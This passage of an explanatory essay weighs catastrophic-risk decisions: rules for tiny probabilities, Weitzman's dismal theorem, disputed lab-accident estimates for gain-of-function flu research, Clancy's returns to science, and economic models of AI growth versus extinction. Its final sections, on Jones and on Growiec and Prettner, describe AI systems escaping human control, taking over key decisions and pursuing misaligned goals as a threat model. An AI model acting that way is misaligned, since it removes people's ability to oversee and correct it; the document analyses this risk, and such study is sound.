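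The table shows the highest acceptable yearly risk for the hypothetical technology that saves 100,000 lives a year. In the last column, the catastrophe is extinction, which prevents 40 trillion future lives.

| Rule | Catastrophe kills 4 billion | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| Bounded disutility, D / (D + 1 billion) | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ignore risks below 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
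| Risk-weighted, r(q) = q² | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800 million |

The strictest rule allows a tenth as much risk as the loosest for a catastrophe that kills 4 billion people, but only 1/80,000 as much for extinction. Most of the disagreement about tiny probabilities is therefore about future generations, and someone who cares only about people now alive can largely avoid it.

Risk aversion doesn't always count against a technology. If the alternative carries its own 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of the 4-billion-death catastrophe, those deaths also count double. The limit under r(q) = q² rises from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 31,000.

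### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists studying climate change found a similar problem that arises even without a mugger's claims. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, which shows that, given limited data and a standard measure of welfare, the expected loss from a catastrophe can have no finite value.

Suppose the utility of consuming an amount c is −1/c, where c = 1 is today's level. Each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level, the loss of utility becomes about ten times as large. If future growth followed a bell curve and economists knew exactly how variable it was, larger falls in consumption would become unlikely fast enough to keep the expected loss finite. But they have to estimate the variability from limited data. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the distribution a fat tail, in which probability declines much more slowly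 as outcomes become more extreme.

For example, suppose the chance that consumption falls by a factor of at least 10ᵏ is 1 in 100k³. The chance is then 1 in 100 for a factor of 10, 1 in 2,700 for a factor of 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a factor of 10 billion. Multiplying each chance by the loss of utility gives about 0.1, 0.4 and 100,000. More extreme disasters add more to the total, just as each extra arrow did for the mugger, so the sum is infinite.

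Weitzman made the loss finite with a limit related to the value of a statistical life, but applied to civilisation as a whole, so he didn't conclude that society should spend everything on preventing climate change. The answer then depends on where the limit is. In the example, the largest term is about 0.4 if the floor on consumption is a thousandth of today's level, and about 14,000 if it is a billionth. We couldn't work out which floor to use by observing the climate or the economy.

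William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as people approach having none. The second assumption implies that society should pay almost anything to avoid even a minute chance of losing nearly all its consumption, whether from climate change or an asteroid, and no society behaves that way. Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in his own model and found an economic catastrophe only when high warming and severe damage were combined with a failure to change policy as the danger became clear.

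Nordhaus gives good reasons to reject an infinite loss, and Broome's point that a finite species can lose only a finite amount supports him. But a finite estimate can still depend mostly on its least certain part, as the expected cost of nuclear accidents did. An analyst in this position should show how the result changes with the assumed worst case, instead of choosing one worst case and reporting a single total.

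### Several catastrophes at once

An analyst who considers a catastrophe in isolation can misjudge it, even if it is finite and well measured. In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that when preventing catastrophes is expensive, society may be right not to prevent some of them, even though preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself.

Suppose society faces two similar catastrophes and would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to prevent either one while the other remained possible. Preventing each costs 18%, so each project is worth doing when considered separately. In Martin and Pindyck's model, again with a utility of −1/c, removing one threat makes the future richer on average, so a further loss matters less. After the first project, society would give up only 16.7% of its remaining consumption for the second. That is less than the 18% it costs,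 so the best policy is to prevent one catastrophe and live with the risk of the other.

A government that approved both projects because each passed its own test would therefore spend too much on prevention. The problem is much less serious when prevention is cheap. If each project cost 1% of consumption instead of 18%, society should do both.

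## Biological research and the risk of an engineered pandemic

Unlike Pascal's mugger, people who worry about biological research can point to how the disaster could happen. Laboratory workers have caught dangerous diseases from samples and infected other people. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidents from 1975 to 2016 that exposed people to high-consequence pathogens, including three that led to outbreaks of SARS. Few people died, but a pathogen that spread more easily could start a pandemic.

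The same research leads to vaccines and drugs. A government could reasonably refuse to fund the riskiest experiments and still want to speed up science as a whole.

### An experiment with disputed odds

In the early 2000s, H5N1 bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes how two laboratories looked for genetic changes that would let it spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in nature. Their work produced viruses that spread more easily than the natural ones. A US advisory board asked them to delay publication in case the details helped someone make a weapon. In 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted over eight months.

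Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, support most work on deadly diseases, which they think carries little or no risk of a global outbreak. They object only to creating new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

They started with four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at American high-security laboratories, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They gave each infection a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. According to a summary quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, this led them to a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, with 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (Both ends of that range use the 0.1% probability. With 0.01%, the low end would be 200.)

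Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two bird flu projects, reached a very different answer in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He calculated that his Rotterdam laboratory, with ten workers, would start an outbreak less than once every 33 billion years. Even if that outbreak killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be only 0.04 deaths a year.

The two upper estimates of the probability differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows where the difference comes from.

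| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, per worker | 14 | No recorded cases doesn't mean no risk |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The accident record already includes vaccinated staff |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record already includes prompt treatment |
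| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | This contradicts the reason for the experiments |

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, used the rule of three to dispute the first adjustment. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year, not much lower than the 0.2% they had used. They also cited three infections among laboratory workers at one US institute in 634,500 hours of high-security work. That is about 1% for each 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and about 700 times Fouchier's starting rate per worker.

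Fouchier's large factors also depend on one another. He multiplies the factors for drugs and quarantine to get a 500-fold reduction in risk, but both measures help only if someone notices the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they could reduce the risk only about tenfold, however well each worked. They also would not help if the accident happened outside a secure laboratory. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of one, believing it was harmless.

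Lipsitch and Inglesby reasonably accept that Fouchier's laboratory is safer than average. But his figure of once in 33 billion years makes no allowance for error in his model. Even a 1% chance that their lower estimate, 0.01% a year, is correct would raise the total risk to 1 in a million a year, about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

### If the virus is harmless, so is the warning

Fouchier also thinks the assumed death tolls are too high. Doctors may miss mild cases of bird flu, which would make the disease look deadlier than it is, and a virus adapted to ferrets may spread poorly in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that the experiments were meant to show which natural viruses threaten people, so if the results don't carry over to humans, the experiments are less useful as well as less dangerous.

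They give an example in which only a quarter of the viruses made this way would be dangerous to people. That would cut the estimated risk by three quarters, but health officials who relied on the experiments would focus on the wrong virus at least three times out of four. Fouchier disagrees that his argument reduces the benefits, and says animal studies can still teach researchers how viruses spread through the air.

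He adds that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to start in nature. Research could offset its risk by making natural pandemics less deadly. Suppose a natural flu pandemic kills 10 million people, or about 330,000 a year on average. Fourteen laboratories were doing this kind of bird flu research in 2017. If each caused 2,000 expected deaths a year, the research would have to prevent about 8% of deaths from natural flu pandemics to offset them. If a single laboratory caused 1.4 million expected deaths a year, even preventing every death from natural flu pandemics wouldn't offset them. On Fouchier's figures, almost any reduction in deaths from natural pandemics would outweigh the risk.

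Only benefits that safer research couldn't provide should count towards that 8%. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) makes a similar point from medical ethics, citing the Nuremberg Code, which permits experiments that endanger life only if the benefits are large enough and nobody could get them more safely.

### Putting the risk in the budget

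The US government commissioned a fuller assessment from Gryphon Scientific, published in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that this research in the United States would accidentally cause a global pandemic. Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. It estimated that a laboratory outbreak of an ordinary flu strain would kill 4 million to 80 million people. If an engineered strain killed as many people, accidents would cause an expected 80 to 80,000 deaths a year.

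Gryphon described the benefits only in words, so readers can easily assume whatever value suits them, as they can with the air-pollution rules whose health benefits no longer have a dollar value. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* proposes avoiding this problem by having funders estimate only the risk, turn it into a price and add that to the cost of the grant. They could then judge the project's scientific merit against its full cost, as they do with other grants. The price could come from a central risk assessment or from compulsory liability insurance.

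At $14.2 million per statistical life, Fouchier's 0.04 expected deaths would add about $600,000 a year to his budget, which a good project might justify. At 2,000 expected deaths, the charge would be $28 billion. Pricing therefore doesn't show which estimate is right, but it gives laboratories a financial reason to find safer methods. An insurer would have a reason to charge too little, because a pandemic would bankrupt it long before it had paid for all the damage. A central assessment therefore seems the better choice for the largest risks.

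### The American funding ban

The US government has chosen to ban federal funding for certain gain-of-function research rather than put a price on its risk. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered funding agencies to pause or review projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. A wider policy dated 20 July 2026 replaced the 2024 rules. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy covers any biological agent that could cause serious harm to society, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Projects that might fall under the ban need a risk-benefit analysis and approval from an independent body. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

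Critics of the experiments have mostly wanted a policy like this. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and the case-by-case review of less clear projects, since no list can anticipate everything. But 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says Lipsitch worries that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. The agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, and those remain on hold. Agencies have until November 2026 to issue detailed guidance.

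A ban broad enough to stop the tuberculosis projects gives up their benefits without removing much of the catastrophic risk. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an escape would probably do far less harm than a new flu virus. The ban also doesn't cover privately funded research, which the government wants Congress to regulate. If the most dangerous experiments moved to laboratories with weaker safety rules, the total risk might rise.

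### Is faster science worth it?

Funders can turn down a dangerous experiment, but many policies that help science, such as better peer review or easier immigration for scientists, would speed up harmless and harmful discoveries alike. The economist Matt Clancy, who ran a programme of grants for such policies, wanted to know whether they did more good than harm. He told 80,000 Hours that if they didn't, his funder might spend its money on something else, but wouldn't try to obstruct science.

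In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) imagines pausing science for a year. This would delay new medicines and higher incomes, but also what he calls the time of perils, a period when small groups could engineer deadly viruses. He assumes this period begins around 2038.

He first works out a simple version for a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. Let U be the value of a whole life, and d the extra chance of dying from an engineered pandemic in each year of the time of perils. If science goes ahead, the child spends one more year in danger, an expected loss of dU. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the total expected loss is 2dU.

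New science takes decades to reach most people, so only the grandchild benefits. If income gains improve that life by a fraction x and health gains by a fraction y, the benefit is about (x + y)U. The two sides are equal when

d\* = (x + y) / 2

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. He measures income on a logarithmic scale where a healthy year of life is worth 2, so x is 0.0025 / 2, or 0.125%. Life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years annually, and he credits science with 56% of that. This adds 0.19 years to a life of 72.8 years, so y is about 0.26%. The break-even risk d\* is then about 0.2% a year.

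His full model covers everyone alive now and later. It assumes that science takes an average of 74 years to benefit people around the world, 20 to become a technology and 54 to spread. It also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. With all this included, the break-even risk falls only to between 0.13% and 0.15%, or 10 million to 12 million extra deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people.

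To estimate the actual risk, Clancy used the 2022 forecasting tournament that also asked about nuclear war. From the median answers on engineered pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100, he calculated yearly risks consistent with them. The table gives the results. The returns, which leave out extinction, show how much more good a dollar does when spent on science than when given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

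| | No time of perils | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity | – | 4% | 10% |
| Extra deaths as a share of the population, per year | 0 | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra deaths per year among 8 billion people | 0 | 170,000 | 3.1 million |
| Return on science, simple health model | 331 | 326 | 239 |
| Return on science, more realistic health model | 69 | 68 | 48 |

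Clancy prefers the lower returns, which come from a model where health gains become harder to find and population growth eventually stops. With either estimate of returns, science is well worth its risk under both sets of forecasts. The experts' figure would have to be more than three times higher to change that. But there were only 14 experts, and Clancy calls the forecasts weak evidence that a time of perils is coming at all.

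### When extinction enters the sum

The result is much less secure if an engineered pandemic could end civilisation. Clancy infers that the yearly extinction risk during the time of perils is 0.00016% based on the superforecasters' answers and about 0.023%, roughly 140 times as high, based on the experts'. Other estimates are closer to the experts'. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford that put the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2% by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk at about 3% over the next century.

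Clancy measures the value of the future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. In his more realistic model with the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of these years, or 11 days. If that year of science also adds a 0.00016% chance of losing the future, its benefit equals the expected loss when the future is worth 0.03 / 0.0000016, or about 19,000 years. With the experts' figures, the two are equal when the future is worth only 95 years.

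Whether the future is worth more than that depends largely on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. The next table applies several rates to a future with today's population and 1% yearly income growth.

| Yearly discount | Value of the future, in years of present wellbeing | Speed up science, using superforecasters' risk? | Speed up science, using experts' risk? |
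|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.1% | 130 | Yes | No |
| 0.2% | 1,700 | Yes | No |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | No | No |

The US government has recommended the 1.1% rate for very long-term decisions, and another study for Clancy's funder used 0.2%. At either rate, the answer depends on which forecasters one believes. For someone who values all future lives equally, even the risk the superforecasters estimate is too high. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future people each lived 70 years, the future would be worth almost 900 million years of present wellbeing.

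Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. One reason is that the participants who best predicted other people's answers, and so presumably understood their arguments, gave lower extinction risks. He also suspects that some experts are simply pessimists, because participants who worried more about AI also gave higher odds to disasters with no obvious connection to it. The most worried third put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%.

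His evidence from past forecasts is weaker. Experts had estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022, and their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks. Apparently one occurred. Even if 2.75 had been the right expectation, the chance of seeing one attack or none would have been about 1 in 4.

### Would a delay make anyone safer?

Slowing science reduces the danger only if new discoveries bring it closer. The necessary knowledge may already be published, with the danger growing as other technology makes that knowledge easier to use. In that case, a pause would delay medicines without delaying the time of perils. Clancy gives this a 50% chance if the experts are right about the risk.

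A pause could also delay the defences. If ordinary scientific progress both starts and ends the dangerous period, pausing for a year delays the whole period without shortening it. Making science 10% faster would shorten a 50-year period to about 45 years. At the experts' rate, that would lower the total risk of extinction from about 1.1% to 1.0%.

But if something else ends the danger at a fixed date, faster science lengthens the dangerous period by starting it sooner. In Clancy's main model, which works much like this, the world has a 2% chance each year of changing beyond recognition, so the time of perils lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year early adds about 2% to the total exposure. To make up for that, the extra year of science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by 2%. Clancy estimates that a year of science normally reduces the risk of death by only 0.26%, about an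 eighth of what is needed.

Research on defences could go faster than that in an emergency. About 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 were related to covid-19, and US funding for infectious disease research rose sharply in response to AIDS and again over fears of bioterrorism. But a surge that follows a first attack would come too late if that attack ended civilisation. The tournament's experts also expected the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic to fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century, even without a transformation by AI, but they were not asked how much of the fall would be due to science.

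Clancy puts the chance that faster science would bring safety sooner at 50%. Multiplying his three probabilities (25% × 50% × 50%) gives about a 6% chance that faster science is dangerous enough to be a mistake. He recognises that a large enough loss in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he doesn't calculate whether it would, because he doesn't trust his model in conditions so far from past experience.

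A rough calculation is still useful. A 6% chance that the experts' 0.023% risk is real amounts to a risk of about 1 in 70,000. At that risk, a year of science worth 11 days of wellbeing breaks even if the future is worth about 2,000 years of wellbeing. However, Clancy's odds also imply a 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science shortens the period of danger. If the possible gain in safety is as large as the possible loss, the two cancel, and the ordinary benefits to health and income determine whether faster science is worthwhile.

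Clancy recommends speeding up science and paying separately for protection against engineered pandemics. That seems right as long as general progress could either raise or lower extinction risk. It would be wrong if there were good evidence that new discoveries were bringing the danger closer much faster than they were improving defences. He makes an exception for fields where the risk is unusually obvious, such as gain-of-function research. Refusing to fund the most dangerous experiments gives up very little of the 11 days, unless those experiments turn out to prevent natural pandemics in a way that safer research can't.

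## Economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

Clancy's model compares the benefits of a year of ordinary science with a small added risk of an engineered pandemic. Economists have made similar calculations for AI, where both the hoped-for benefits and the feared catastrophe are larger. If AI systems could do research by themselves, the economy might grow much faster than it ever has. But many researchers fear that such systems could escape human control and kill everyone.

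In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk from AI would be worth taking for the sake of growth. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and tries out annual extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up".

### When to switch the AI off

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate g for as long as people use the AI, but each year of use carries a chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). People then switch the AI off and consume c every year from then on. If death has a utility of zero, expected utility is proportional to

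e^(−δT) × u(c)

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

One more year of AI raises consumption by gc. This adds gc × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the utility of an extra dollar. The same year carries a chance δ of losing u(c). People should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

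The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values the life of an American with 40 years left to live at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. It therefore makes sense to start only if the annual risk is no higher than 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%. This is the break-even probability again, with faster growth as the benefit and everyone's life as the loss.

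With a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, so people should start the AI and run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones calls γ and which measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

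If today's consumption is set to 1, the value of a year of life with logarithmic utility is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 11/7, a rise of 57%.

| Curvature (γ) | Rise in consumption | Years of AI growth | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
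| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With a 2% annual risk, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, so people should never start the AI, whatever the value of γ. Raising the annual risk, which nobody has measured, from 1% to 2% can therefore change the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to none.

With logarithmic utility, the one-in-three gamble passes the test only narrowly. Survivors' utility rises from 6 to 10, but the chance of extinction lowers the expected value to 6.7. If the annual risk were 1.3%, the same 40 years would give an expected value of 5.9, less than the 6 from never starting.

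Someone with a γ of 2 accepts far less risk because their utility has a ceiling. On a scale where life today has a utility of 6, no amount of consumption can raise utility above 7. Some philosophers use bounded utility to resist Pascal's mugger, but here it makes people cautious, because they already have most of the utility they could ever have and would lose all of it by dying.

By the same reasoning, richer people would accept less risk than poorer ones. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, and would accept an annual risk of up to 4% to get 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times their consumption, and would accept no more than 0.8%. At an annual risk of 1%, only the first person would want to start the AI, even if both agreed on every fact about it.

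### Longer lives and larger gambles

Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds and permanently raises growth. He compares it with a world without AI in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. In some versions, successful AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, consumption becomes infinite immediately.

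| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it to more than a quarter. This is because the utility from consumption has an upper limit, while each extra year of life is worth about as much as the last.

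Most of that quarter comes from a short calculation. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and the 1% death rate brings the total discount rate to 2%. A constant stream of good years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, the total falls to 1.5% and the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Someone who could trade 50 years for a chance at 67 would break even at a 25% risk of getting nothing.

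One reason to be wary of this result is that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's risk is the same. Jones recognises that many people think extinction is worse and might set stricter limits.

The other problem is that, in the model, people can get longer lives only by taking the gamble. In slides from August 2025, Jones himself raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medical research. If narrow AI could halve the death rate without any risk of extinction, then with a γ of 2, the extra growth from the more dangerous AI would justify an extinction risk of only about 4%.

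### How much to spend on prevention

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that someone will build the AI. He considers a single extinction risk at the end of a dangerous period of about ten years. People earn y, spend x of it on prevention and consume the rest, c = y − x. The risk δ(x) falls as they spend more. They choose x to maximise

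u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where V is the utility of the life they would have after the dangerous period and β discounts it to the present. An extra dollar of prevention costs u′(c) in lost consumption. If it lowers the risk by −δ′(x), it gains −δ′(x) × βV. The best amount makes these equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns this into a rule about s, the share of income that goes to prevention:

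s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and v is now the value of a person's whole remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, v is about 180. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The rough estimate is then

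0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

Only the last of the three factors comes from data; the other two are assumed. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal". By March he wrote only that it "could be optimal", which describes such a calculation more accurately.

His full model needs more inputs. The table shows the main ones in the March 2025 version.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Basis |
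|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without prevention | 1% | 0% to 2% | Assumed, below the median in surveys of AI researchers |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% | Assumed |
| Share of that removable part eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% | Assumed |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | Assumed |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | US policy, from choices about small risks |
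| Curvature (γ) | 2 | Fixed | Convention among economists |

On the baseline inputs, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or nearly $5 trillion a year for the United States, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. The best share would be 8.3% if the risk without prevention were 0.5%, 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable part.

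The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In the baseline, the first dollar brings benefits worth about $4 (Jones's simpler approximation gives $3). The benefit is proportional to the initial risk, so people should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%. They should also spend nothing if the risk is 1% but only a tenth of it can be removed.

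Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain input from a range in which every value was equally likely. The best amount to spend on prevention was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and it averaged 8.1% of GDP. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and zero was best in only 12.8% of runs. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't give the probability that prevention is worthwhile.

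In his August 2025 slides, Jones presents the same results but makes a more modest recommendation. He writes that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. That comes to about $3,000 per American over a decade. At $10 million per life, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered each person's risk of dying by 3 in 10,000, for example from 1% to 0.97%. A sceptic could still doubt that the money would reduce the risk by even that much, but the claim is much easier to defend than a call to spend a sixth of GDP.

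### Lashkari's criticisms

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises the spending paper for tackling an important question despite the lack of data. But in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he challenges several parts of both models, including the curvature of utility.

Studies of how much people pay for safety give some evidence on γ, the curvature of utility. In Jones's framework, if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, a 1% rise in income raises the value of a life by (γ + 1/6)%. A γ of 2 implies a rise of about 2.2%. The studies Lashkari cites find a rise of only 0.5% to 1%, which implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8.

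If γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and far more risk is optimal in the first model. With a γ of 0.5, 10% growth and an annual risk of 1% or 2%, utility would eventually grow by about 5% a year, faster than the chance of survival shrank. Expected utility would keep rising the longer people ran the AI, so they should never stop, although this would make extinction certain in the end. The devil's series of trades has the same problem, since each step seems to be an improvement but the whole series ends in disaster.

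That absurd result gives more reason to doubt the extrapolation than the studies, which compare people whose incomes differ modestly and who face small risks to their own lives. The studies can't show how much people would value a 55-fold rise in consumption, or whether they would risk everyone's life to get it.

Curvature matters much less in the spending model. Lowering γ from 2 to 0.5, with the other baseline inputs unchanged, raises the best share of GDP to spend on safety from about 16% to 19%, because giving up a large part of one's income then hurts less. Someone who agrees with Lashkari about curvature could be more willing to build AI as a result and still want to spend heavily on making it safe.

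Lashkari also questions the figure of 0.01 for η, the effectiveness of spending. With that figure, the rough estimate comes to about $1,000 per person, while recommended spending in the baseline model is nearly $14,000. The estimates differ mainly because η is 0.275 in the baseline solution, more than 27 times the value in the rough estimate. Neither value comes from a study of safety spending.

Jones introduced his question by comparing AI with covid-19. Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Lashkari replies that the pandemic killed identifiable people and the costs of responding to it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and the benefit of spending to reduce it is less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable,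 yet the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting it. But the country may be spending too little on climate change, and Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for covid-19.

The decision to develop AI is also hard to separate from the decision to make it safe. Many proposals for preventing a catastrophe, such as holding back a dangerous system, would also slow AI down. The cost of prevention would then include losing some of the growth that Jones assumes in his spending model. Lashkari adds that a catastrophe could take forms other than death, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, and the value of a statistical life is little help in pricing those.

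He also asks what people should do if they can't settle on a probability. One option is maximin, the worst-case rule that Kavka rejected for nuclear deterrence. If only the initial risk is in doubt and it could be as high as 2%, maximin implies spending 23.2% of GDP on prevention. But if prevention might also be completely useless, the worst case is a high risk that no money can reduce, and maximin implies spending nothing. Caution can therefore justify either heavy spending or none, so a government still has to judge how likely its spending is to work.

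### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

The models so far treat extinction as a single event. In a paper revised in April 2026, Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide it into stages and allow it to come long after AI has taken over. The title uses a slang term for the probability that AI causes human extinction. Their tree has four branches:

1. AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people arrives, with probability p₁.
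2. It takes over the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere, with probability p₂.
3. Its goals are misaligned, meaning incompatible with human flourishing, with probability p₃.
4. If its goals start out well aligned, it fails to correct them when circumstances change, with probability p₄.

Extinction follows from either of the last two failures, so its total probability is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

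If each of the four probabilities is one half, the total is 1/8 + 1/16, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate branches. They made up sets of values to match the disputed totals that well-known people have given in public.

The later branches also cover cases in which the AI does not ignore people from the start. An AI might pursue a version of human welfare that omits something people need, such as fresh water, and take that away once it has the technology to do so. Rapid growth might cause environmental damage that the AI never learned to take into account. Or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

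Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They mainly compare 30% growth with a takeover to 1.75% growth without one, using a discount rate of 3%. If people could get, say, 10% growth while staying in charge, they would have much of the benefit without risking a takeover, so the acceptable risk of one would be lower.

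With the preferred γ of 1.5, people should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. If extinction is certain but comes later, a takeover is worthwhile only if humanity has at least 196 years first. If the danger keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, people should never accept it.

These limits are much stricter than Jones's, and curvature is only part of the reason. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence and measure today's consumption as a multiple of that level. Their results match a multiple of about 47,000, apparently because they divided yearly consumption in dollars by a subsistence level of one dollar. At a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones took from American policy. The last column of the table repeats their calculation with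 a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's models.

| Curvature (γ) | Acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

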